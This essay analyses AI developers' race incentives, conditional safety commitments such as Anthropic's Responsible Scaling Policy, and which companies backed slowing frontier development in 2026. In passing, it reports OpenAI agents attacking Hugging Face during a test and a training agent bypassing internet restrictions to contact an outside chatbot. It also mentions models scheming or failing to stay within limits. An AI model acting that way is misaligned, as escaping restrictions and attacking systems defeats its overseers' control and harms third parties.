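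People may carry out a threat to block an agreement even when doing so hurts them. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports experiments in which players voted on the minimum number of members an agreement needed, then decided whether to join. The minimum worked very well when the efficient outcome required every player to join. When it required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked profitable agreements, possibly because they thought it unfair that others could free ride.

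If AI executives behave the same way, C has more reason to fear that its refusal will prevent an agreement. But A and B might also reject a sensible agreement because it leaves D out, even though D's absence costs them only about 1% of their sales. However, executives answer to investors and boards, who may care less about fairness than people in an experiment do.

### Signing without complying

The calculations so far assume that every signatory adopts the practice. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge assume the same of the countries they model, whose signatures are binding. A voluntary pledge doesn't guarantee adoption. If C signed but secretly skipped the practice, it would get the same 21% as if it had openly held out, and A and B would again lose 19% of their sales. Making C pivotal would not prevent this, because the agreement would already have started once C signed.

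A and B would notice that they were losing customers, but C could say it had simply built a better model. If the practice were, for example, never to reward or punish a model's written reasoning during training, A and B would find it hard to disprove C's claim from the finished product. They would need to see C's training records or send in an evaluator.

The other developers might not bother to check whether a distant laggard like D was complying, because its cheating would do them so little harm. D could then keep cheating as it caught up, when its models would be more dangerous and would take more of the others' customers.

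### The hope of catching up

A laggard may care more about next year's market than this year's. Suppose C expects to gain two units on all its rivals over the next year, which would make it level with B and raise its share from 3.5% to 21%. If A, B and C all drop by a fixed two units, C still catches up with B and ends the year with 21%.

An agreement that makes everyone improve at the same speed would keep C three units behind A, with 3.5% of the market. Being pivotal would no longer make signing a small sacrifice for C, because refusing would preserve its chance of reaching 21%. By signing, C would give up almost 18 points of market share next year instead of 0.04, so it would agree only if it thought the agreement removed a risk of more than 80%.

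The form of the penalty can therefore change who holds out. A trailing developer that is confident of catching up might accept an anti-scheming method that sets every developer back a few points once, but still refuse to join a pacing agreement with the same rivals. A leader that expects others to catch up would prefer the pacing agreement, since equal speeds would preserve its lead.

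## What do developers' written policies promise when they are ahead or behind?

Some developers have put in writing that their safety measures depend on what rivals do. The most detailed statement is probably in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. The latest edition as of early November 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. An appendix describes three situations involving competitors and what Anthropic promises to do in each.

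| Situation | Condition | Promise | Does it include delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Careful rivals | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
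| Better safeguard at a rival | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

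Anthropic decides for itself which situation it is in. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision about each risk assessment and the development plans that depend on it. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds and will have to use its best judgement. It doesn't define "soon" or a "significant lead" in months.

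### How the three promises would work

Suppose Anthropic has a clear lead of six months and needs four months to show that its model is safe. It promises to take those four months, and would still be ahead afterwards. If the work took nine months, the promise would lapse after six months at most, with three months of work left. It could lapse earlier, because it holds only until a rival will "soon" have a highly capable model.

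Public scores would be a poor guide to whether the condition holds. Anthropic's lead of about seven months on Epoch's index in November disappeared in eight days. The condition also depends partly on how much AI speeds up research inside each company, which public benchmarks don't measure.

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies to overall risk, so the company wouldn't have to copy any particular practice. If every rival stopped rewarding or punishing its models' written reasoning, Anthropic could keep doing so and try to offset the added risk with closer monitoring.

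This promise also depends on every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will. None of them has signed anything, but if even one lacks strong safeguards, or can't show that it has them, Anthropic has no duty to match the others. Anthropic would have to decide whether a developer such as Moonshot, which was about four months behind it in July, is one of these competitors.

If every developer promised to match the others' safeguards, the result would depend on where they started. They would have to keep up with one another if all had strong safeguards, but could continue racing without breaking a promise if all had weak ones. A threshold agreement would avoid this problem.

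The promise about a better safeguard requires evidence from only one competitor and applies to models of any capability, but it depends on what counts as a comparable cost. In the reference's illustration, a practice that lowers a developer's capability by 2 would cost C about $3 billion a year in sales and A about $46 billion. If C adopted the practice and A had made Anthropic's promise, A could argue that its own cost wasn't comparable. A laggard that adopts a costly practice first may therefore put little pressure on the leader.

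Both promises of delay cover only highly capable models, but a less capable model could scheme too. If a model might plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that the model won't. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself, but it doesn't guarantee that it will or promise to delay a model until it does.

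### Is Anthropic's AI capable enough for the promises to apply?

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice both the rate expected without a significant contribution from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Automated research must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

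In November, the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. According to her summary, the investigators thought AI automation was probably most of the reason for the continued faster pace, though the public version of the report leaves out their evidence.

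Anthropic was more cautious in its filing to sell shares to the public, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR also used the previous twelve months as its baseline, whereas the policy requires a longer one from before AI contributed much. But this may not matter for the promise about a clear lead, because that promise also applies when Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model.

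Anthropic's promises to delay may not apply even if it has crossed the threshold. They apply only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no rival will soon cross it, or strong evidence that all the rivals in range have contained catastrophic risk.

### A close race with an unproven rival

Neither promise of delay applies if Anthropic has a close rival that hasn't shown strong safeguards. In several of the race models, this is also when both companies are most tempted to cut corners. A conditional pledge would be useful here, but Anthropic has promised only more disclosure and extra approval.

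If it judges that the industry's AI systems pose a high risk, and continues partly because other developers would create much of that risk anyway, it must explain this in its next Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months. The explanation must cover:

- how Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
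- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve the report. In some cases, Anthropic must also ask an outside reviewer to comment publicly. The reviewer can criticise the decision but cannot stop it, and the comments may come after the board has approved the report.

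Anthropic can still choose to pause. It made this explicit in April's version 3.1, after readers found the original wording unclear (Anthropic, 2026), and version 3.4 commits it to "strongly consider" a pause outside the three situations. In late November, it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026). But rivals can't rely on Anthropic to pause, because it is free not to.

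### What the earlier versions promised

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage. Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without the necessary safety and security measures.

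These versions had escape clauses too. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Under the broader clause in version 2, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government for regulation.

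Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced the general duty with the three conditional promises. The change makes the most practical difference when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are. Under version 2, it had to keep its safeguards in place unless it concluded that a rival was dangerous, but under version 3 it has no duty to delay unless it has evidence of a clear lead or of careful rivals.

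Anthropic can also change the conditions themselves. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give rivals notice. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### What other developers have written

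OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also published policies that depend on what other developers do. The table gives the relevant parts of four documents from 2018 and 2025.

| Document | Condition | What the developer may or will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first | Stop competing with the project and start assisting it |
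| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version) | Other relevant developers don't adopt similar protections | It may not adopt all of its own |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Its model wouldn't uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Its strictest measures, including stopping development, don't apply |

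The OpenAI framework and the second version of Anthropic's policy have similar escape clauses. To lower its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If OpenAI followed these conditions, a careless release by a distant laggard with a weak model should change little, while one by a close rival could matter much more.

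A rival's release could reduce Meta's duties, even though Meta's condition doesn't directly mention how careful rivals are. If a rival has already released a model that gives attackers the same help, Meta's model may no longer uniquely enable the scenario.

The pledge in OpenAI's Charter is unusual because it applies only when OpenAI is behind. The Charter gives a typical trigger as a rival having a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would have to accept that the rival was both safety-conscious and likely to win. A developer that was behind but still hoped to catch up would have good reason to doubt both.

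### The argument for making safety promises depend on rivals

Anthropic mainly argues that AI safety is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on several developers, so if the careful ones pause while the others continue, the least careful set the pace. The careful ones may also lose their ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

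In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also gave three practical reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds:** its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Longer laboratory studies take so much time that more powerful models are available before they finish.
- **Slow government action:** policymakers have given priority to competitiveness and growth, so Anthropic couldn't count on regulation to bind its rivals.
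- **Safeguards that one company can't provide:** it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers isn't currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet. It decided that this would defeat the purpose, and rewrote the policy before reaching the levels that required those safeguards.

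A common agreement could also make some safeguards less demanding. At the highest capability levels, Anthropic recommends strong protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer acting alone would have to protect its weights from other developers, but developers under a credible common safety regime wouldn't, because each would know that the others had strong safeguards.

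Gan's model supports only part of the argument about collective action. In the model, acting together is far more effective, but one company that almost stops capability research on its own still makes the world safer. Anthropic's stronger claim, that a lone pause could make the world less safe, depends on factors the model leaves out. Gan's companies are identical, so a pause can't put a less careful developer in the lead. If a careful leader's safety research also protects everyone, losing that research could outweigh the benefit of the pause.

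### The case against dropping the old promise

The research organisation GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without putting enough in their place. But its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. GovAI considers the new reports valuable for transparency, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

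The dispute is partly about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change in a personal capacity on the day Anthropic announced it. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself. He had earlier suggested that if-then commitments include an escape clause for cases where a developer that wasn't following them was close to building more capable models.

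A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that, in conversations over the previous few years, Anthropic employees had definitely not presented the commitment as conditional on what other companies did. The commenter objected to those conversations but had no complaint about what Karnofsky himself had said.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. He thanked the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep them, but thought the change made future trust and coordination harder, between developers and with governments. In a second post, he described the new policy as a plan that Anthropic could change at any time rather than a set of commitments. He agreed with another commentator, Peter Wildeford, that if Anthropic failed to meet its own recommendations for the industry even while ahead, voluntary self-governance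 would largely have failed.

The escape clauses weaken this criticism somewhat, since a close reader of the old policy could see that Anthropic might lower its safeguards. But the clauses covered only some situations, and Anthropic dropped the general duty in version 3 before saying that any of those situations had occurred. In explaining the change, Anthropic wrote that the problem it feared hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

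The loss of trust also matters for a threshold agreement, because each signatory has to believe that the others will keep their promises when that becomes expensive. A conditional promise may be easier to believe than an unconditional one that would ruin the company that kept it. But rivals could reasonably ask for notice before anyone changes the terms, or for someone other than the developer to judge whether the conditions hold.

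Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made a broader promise outside the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei hadn't explained how he would find out. The promise doesn't depend on competitors, but it requires Anthropic to change its mind about AI as a whole, not just to doubt a single model.

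### Comparing the policies with the race models

Anthropic's promise for when it has a clear lead closely resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader uses its lead to be safer. The promise gives Anthropic slightly more protection against losing first place, because it can lapse while Anthropic is still slightly ahead. The leader in the model can also rely on the runner-up's own fear of a disaster, which is not a factor in Anthropic's promise.

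Together with the promise to match careful rivals, it looks more like the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader can benefit from waiting for the laggard if both are careful once they are level. Anthropic's promises cover the leader's part, but no rival has promised to be careful after catching up. Anthropic could therefore give up its lead and have no careful rival to match.

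The escape clauses limit what a developer loses if a rival is careless, which may make the developer more willing to adopt a safeguard. They don't make it more careful when it is ahead. If several close rivals have similar clauses, one careless release could also weaken safeguards at all of them.

In Roussel and colleagues' example, the leader needs to commit to racing if a distant laggard refuses to pause. None of these policies includes such a threat. Anthropic makes nearly the opposite commitment, promising to delay when it has a clear lead, however careless the laggard is. In every other situation, it keeps the right to pause.

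## Which developers have backed restraint, and from what position?

The reference's illustration suggests that a leader will want its close rivals to match its restraint, and that a developer a few units behind is the most likely to refuse. Real developers have faced several public requests for restraint since 2023. Some responded as predicted, but developers in similar positions often gave different answers, and much of what they signed required them to give up almost nothing.

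### A pause that would have bound only the leader

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, whose signatories called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier and was well ahead, so it would have borne most of the loss. The frontier was then gaining 8 points a year on Epoch's index, so a six-month pause would have meant forgoing about 4 points of progress. OpenAI's rivals could have spent that time catching up.

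Elon Musk signed the letter, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports. He was setting up xAI at the time and had no model to pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign, and no major developer adopted the pause.

Anthropic's position does not easily explain its absence, because a pause at GPT-4's level would have helped it catch up with OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) instead explains that he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. The models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, he argues, so developers would have had no good use for the extra time. He wrote this three years later, when Anthropic was near the front.

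### Seoul and the EU code

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

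OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks, so signing committed them to little that was new. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere met the deadline, and xAI published a draft. Mistral, Samsung, Inflection AI, the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi missed the deadline. All five were some way behind the leaders, which fits the earlier point that a distant laggard's early signature is weak evidence of what it will do. But Cohere was also a distant laggard, and it kept its promise. A small developer with no dangerous model may have seen no need to hurry.

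The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, which led Epoch's index at the time, signed the whole code, as did Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Act still applied to Meta, so refusing probably saved it less than it might seem.

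xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A refusal to sign a whole code is therefore poor evidence that a developer doesn't care about catastrophic risk, since xAI accepted the part that deals with it. Mistral and Meta were both behind the leaders and made opposite choices. Mistral is a European company that sells heavily to European customers, which may explain its signature better than its capability does.

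### What employees signed in July 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic moved narrowly ahead of OpenAI on Epoch's index. That month it also warned that AI was speeding up its own development. Scientific American reported that Anthropic planned to spend the following months meeting governments, researchers and rival companies to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

In July 2026, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask for a pause, and no developer gave up anything when its staff signed. One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, and The Decoder counted more than 1,200 in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

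The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Their companies ranged from the leader to developers about seven months behind, so people at trailing developers were also concerned about the pace of research. But an employee's signature doesn't commit the company, and signatories don't always have much confidence in pacing. According to The Decoder, Google signatory Danny Sawyer thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

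The heads of two trailing developers also proposed restraint that month, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, suggested an industry body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Musk suggested that developers give competitors early access to their models to check for security risks. His proposal would also have given xAI, which was more than seven months behind, an early look at the leaders' models.

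### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

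It is unclear whether the essay came from the leader. Anthropic was close behind OpenAI in published capability, trailing by two points on Epoch's index. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the race, referring to its business, which had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would provide time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The market-share formula supports the claim about commercial advantage if every company accepts the same fixed penalty. He made a similar argument about an international speed limit on self-improving AI. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes him as saying that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic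 advantage.

But Amodei also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In April, Transformer estimated that lead at about seven months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If Transformer's estimate is right, American companies can't gain that much time by slowing down among themselves unless China slows down too or their lead grows.

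The heads of three rival developers responded favourably within nine hours of the essay, and Zuckerberg replied after three days. The table lists all four replies and each developer's position. The gaps for Google, Meta and xAI are from the end of July, when Anthropic held the record.

| Developer | Position | Response | New commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader by two points | Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier | Embedded evaluators |
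| Anthropic | Two points behind | Amodei wrote the essay | Embedded evaluators |
| Google | 6.7 months behind | Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work | None |
| Meta | 7.0 months behind | Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary | None |
| xAI | 7.4 months behind | Musk wrote "Dario is right" | None |

Google, Meta and xAI were within a month of one another in capability, yet their leaders gave three different answers, so the size of the gap cannot fully explain the difference.

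The replies are also a poor guide to what each developer had done. Meta's chief executive resisted a general slowdown, but ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had held back its own model for safety and security reasons. Musk endorsed the slowdown without committing xAI to anything.

Altman replied with an endorsement and a promise that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. The Los Angeles Times article quotes him as saying that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and monitoring "have significant costs", but he thought pacing was worth it. He said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation before starting.

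Two other executives, both outside the leading group, responded to the plan. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent auditors but didn't want a handful of companies to control the technology, The Indian Express reported. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few powerful companies in one country agreeing on limits for everyone. Cohere had signed in Seoul and published its framework, so Gomez may have objected more to who would set the terms than to safety rules in general.

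### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax", Mint reported in *AI development pace debate grows*.

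None of those measures requires a developer to give up capability or slow down. The signatories included both leaders, three developers about seven months behind in July, and a chipmaker. Meta signed despite Zuckerberg's doubts about a general slowdown. The accord is therefore good evidence that American companies at very different distances from the frontier will accept outside checks, at least when the president invites them to. It provides little evidence about who would accept a loss of capability.

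### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

The two leading developers made the biggest sacrifices for restraint in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked the Hugging Face platform during a test in July. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says the company then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and slowed other development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the training pause lasted two weeks and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

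At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point. OpenAI was still two points ahead of Anthropic when it released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so it gave up less than the lead it ended up with. This fits the race models, in which a leader can accept a penalty smaller than its lead. But in August OpenAI didn't know what Anthropic would release, and its own best public model had been slightly behind.

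On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). About a week later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

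OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after the shelved GPT-6.1 was due. For the last eight days of that wait, Anthropic led by about eight points. We can't say how much of that gap GPT-6.1 would have closed. A company might also withhold a model that ignores its limits simply because customers wouldn't want it. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Altman later said slowing down had come at a real competitive cost.

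Anthropic gave up sales in April by withholding Mythos while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer. It has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

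Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argued that the evaluator commitment was credible because it requires developers to spend money, give up confidentiality and limit managers' freedom. The access has turned out to be narrower than promised. Zvi wrote in December that Anthropic and OpenAI were both giving evaluators access, but not to everything an employee can see, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property. Narrower access also means that developers give up less to keep the commitment.

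Anthropic's clearest sacrifice of speed came at the end of November. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to projects such as alignment. If the delay set progress back by a full six weeks, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points.

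OpenAI had caught up by then, so Anthropic had no public lead to give up. Theoretical models in which a leader is careful only within its lead would not have predicted this delay. Anthropic may have had a better unreleased AI model, or expected to recover the time later. It may also have cared more about the risk than those theoretical models assume. We don't know which, and we won't see the effect until Anthropic's next generation of AI models comes out.

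Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation that would bind every frontier developer. At 14 points a year, a developer would lose at most half a point in 14 days, and between 2.3 and 3.5 points in 60 to 90 days. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

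Anthropic will accept a short delay alone and says it would accept one at least four times as long if its rivals had to do the same. This is close to a conditional pledge, but the condition is a law rather than the rivals' own promises.

These sacrifices didn't stop either company from advancing quickly. Between Amodei's September essay and the November delay, Anthropic released the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2. In his second essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. Zvi agrees that it sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it doesn't always.

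### Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese developers mostly rejected the call to slow down. Mint reported that their senior executives have generally not advocated slower development as a safety measure. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* describes a burst of releases, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, that came while Amodei was urging restraint. In December, Kanchwala found that Chinese AI experts were still arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety measures.

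Moonshot and DeepSeek are in a position similar to C's in the reference's illustration. In July, Moonshot was about four months behind Anthropic, close enough to gain customers if the leaders weakened their models. NDTV Profit reports that Moonshot had raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. Investors at this scale probably expect both companies to keep catching up.

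Nobody has offered Chinese developers a deal in which both sides accept the same penalty. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that Amodei wanted the United States to tighten curbs on Chinese developers while its own companies slowed down. A Chinese developer that supported his plan would have been backing restrictions on itself that were meant to keep it behind. A refusal therefore doesn't show how it would respond if the leading developers promised to adopt a safety practice on the condition that it did too.

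The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses Roussel and colleagues' model to make a related criticism. The essay assumes that China won't stop, as in the model's "Subversion" case, and relies on export controls to hold it back. In the model, a distant laggard becomes willing to pause when it thinks a catastrophe would be worse, and chip controls don't change that belief.

Some Chinese officials already share part of the concern. Two days after the essay, a Chinese standards body published a framework warning that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. The Straits Times article says the body called for vigilance about whether the technology would outrun human control. That same week, Chinese state media accused the American companies of protecting their dominance.

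Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to keep going. DeepSeek and its peers built their following on open-weight models, as an alternative to paying for closed ones. One DeepSeek engineer told Nikkei Asia that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit, though his view isn't DeepSeek's official position. But the business model can't fully explain the resistance to a slowdown, since Chinese state media object mainly to American dominance.

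### Does position explain who backed restraint?

The leading developers proposed much of the restraint in 2026 and made the clearest sacrifices. Among the trailing developers, Google and xAI endorsed the idea and Meta didn't, while Cohere and the Chinese developers objected to some or all of the plan. This is some evidence that leaders have more reason to want restraint. But it comes from two companies over a few months, and their earlier behaviour doesn't match whether they were leading very closely.

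OpenAI was in the lead at the time of both calls to slow down, in March 2023 and September 2026. Its chief executive didn't sign the first but supported the second. Musk supported both, and was behind each time. Of the three, only Anthropic changed both its position and its stance. It opposed the first call when it was well behind and supported the second when it was close to the front. AI had also become much more capable by then, which could instead explain Anthropic's change in stance.

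The timing suggests that safety incidents prompted the restraint. OpenAI paused training in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and again in September, after another agent escaped its restrictions. Business Standard also mentions two Anthropic employees who resigned that autumn with warnings about safety. But the developers with the most capable agents are probably also the most likely to have serious incidents, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of being alarmed. Amodei said, however, that Anthropic's November delay wasn't a response to any specific incident.

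Companies may also have been trying to avoid harsher rules. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Congress was under pressure before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. The threat of harsher rules could explain why rivals who rarely agree did so within nine hours, but not why Zuckerberg, whose company faced the same Congress, took a different view that week.

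Planned share sales alone are a poor explanation for why developers backed pacing. Anthropic was preparing a sale when it called for pacing, and investors might value a reputation for safety. But OpenAI backed pacing while postponing its own sale, a delay that Altman said would leave it freer to do safety work. A company that wanted to impress investors also might not announce that its next model would be late.

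Leading developers may back restraint because they believe the risk is greater. They can test stronger models before anyone else sees them, and Amodei argues that today's models provide far more evidence about what can go wrong than those of 2023 did. But if a company gets that evidence by being ahead, its belief and its position can't be treated as separate causes. Musk is at least one exception, since he was worried before he had a model.

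The remaining explanation is that leading developers want to protect their market position. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Anthropic's plan a way to raise rivals' costs, and Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the companies whose executives called for a slowdown were speeding up their work on computing power and new models. David Sacks, a former Trump official, wrote in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't slow down voluntarily, their call for a slowdown was a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season ploy.

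By December, both companies had slowed parts of their work without any law requiring it, so they had partly passed Sacks's test. But the delays were short, and a company might accept them to win rules that would hurt its rivals more. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe but couldn't risk falling behind would also slow down a little on its own and ask for a law to slow everyone down by more. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its proposal for 60 to 90 days are equally consistent with both motives.

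## Could side payments bring a reluctant developer in?

A side payment is money, technology, computing power or another benefit that a developer receives for joining an agreement. It can work only if joining creates a joint gain, meaning that the other members gain more than the developer loses. They can then compensate the developer for its loss and still be better off.

In the reference's illustration, an agreement already binds A and B, and C is deciding whether to join. C would lose 17.5 percentage points of market share by joining, while A and B together would gain only 17.3, because D would pick up the rest. If market share were all that mattered, C would refuse even if A and B gave it everything they gained.

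Lower risk can create the joint gain that side payments need. Suppose each developer's payoff is its market share times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and C's joining cuts the risk from 8% to 5%. C then needs at least 0.160 of the market's total value to join, and A and B can pay up to 0.188. Almost all of C's lost sales go to A and B, so even a small cut, to anything below about 7.8%, would create a joint gain.

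### What C's signature costs

In the $100 billion market used earlier, C would need $16 billion a year, more than four times its sales without an agreement. A gains only $13.7 billion, so B would have to contribute at least $2.3 billion. B would prefer A to pay as much as possible, so the two could disagree over how to split the payment before they approach C.

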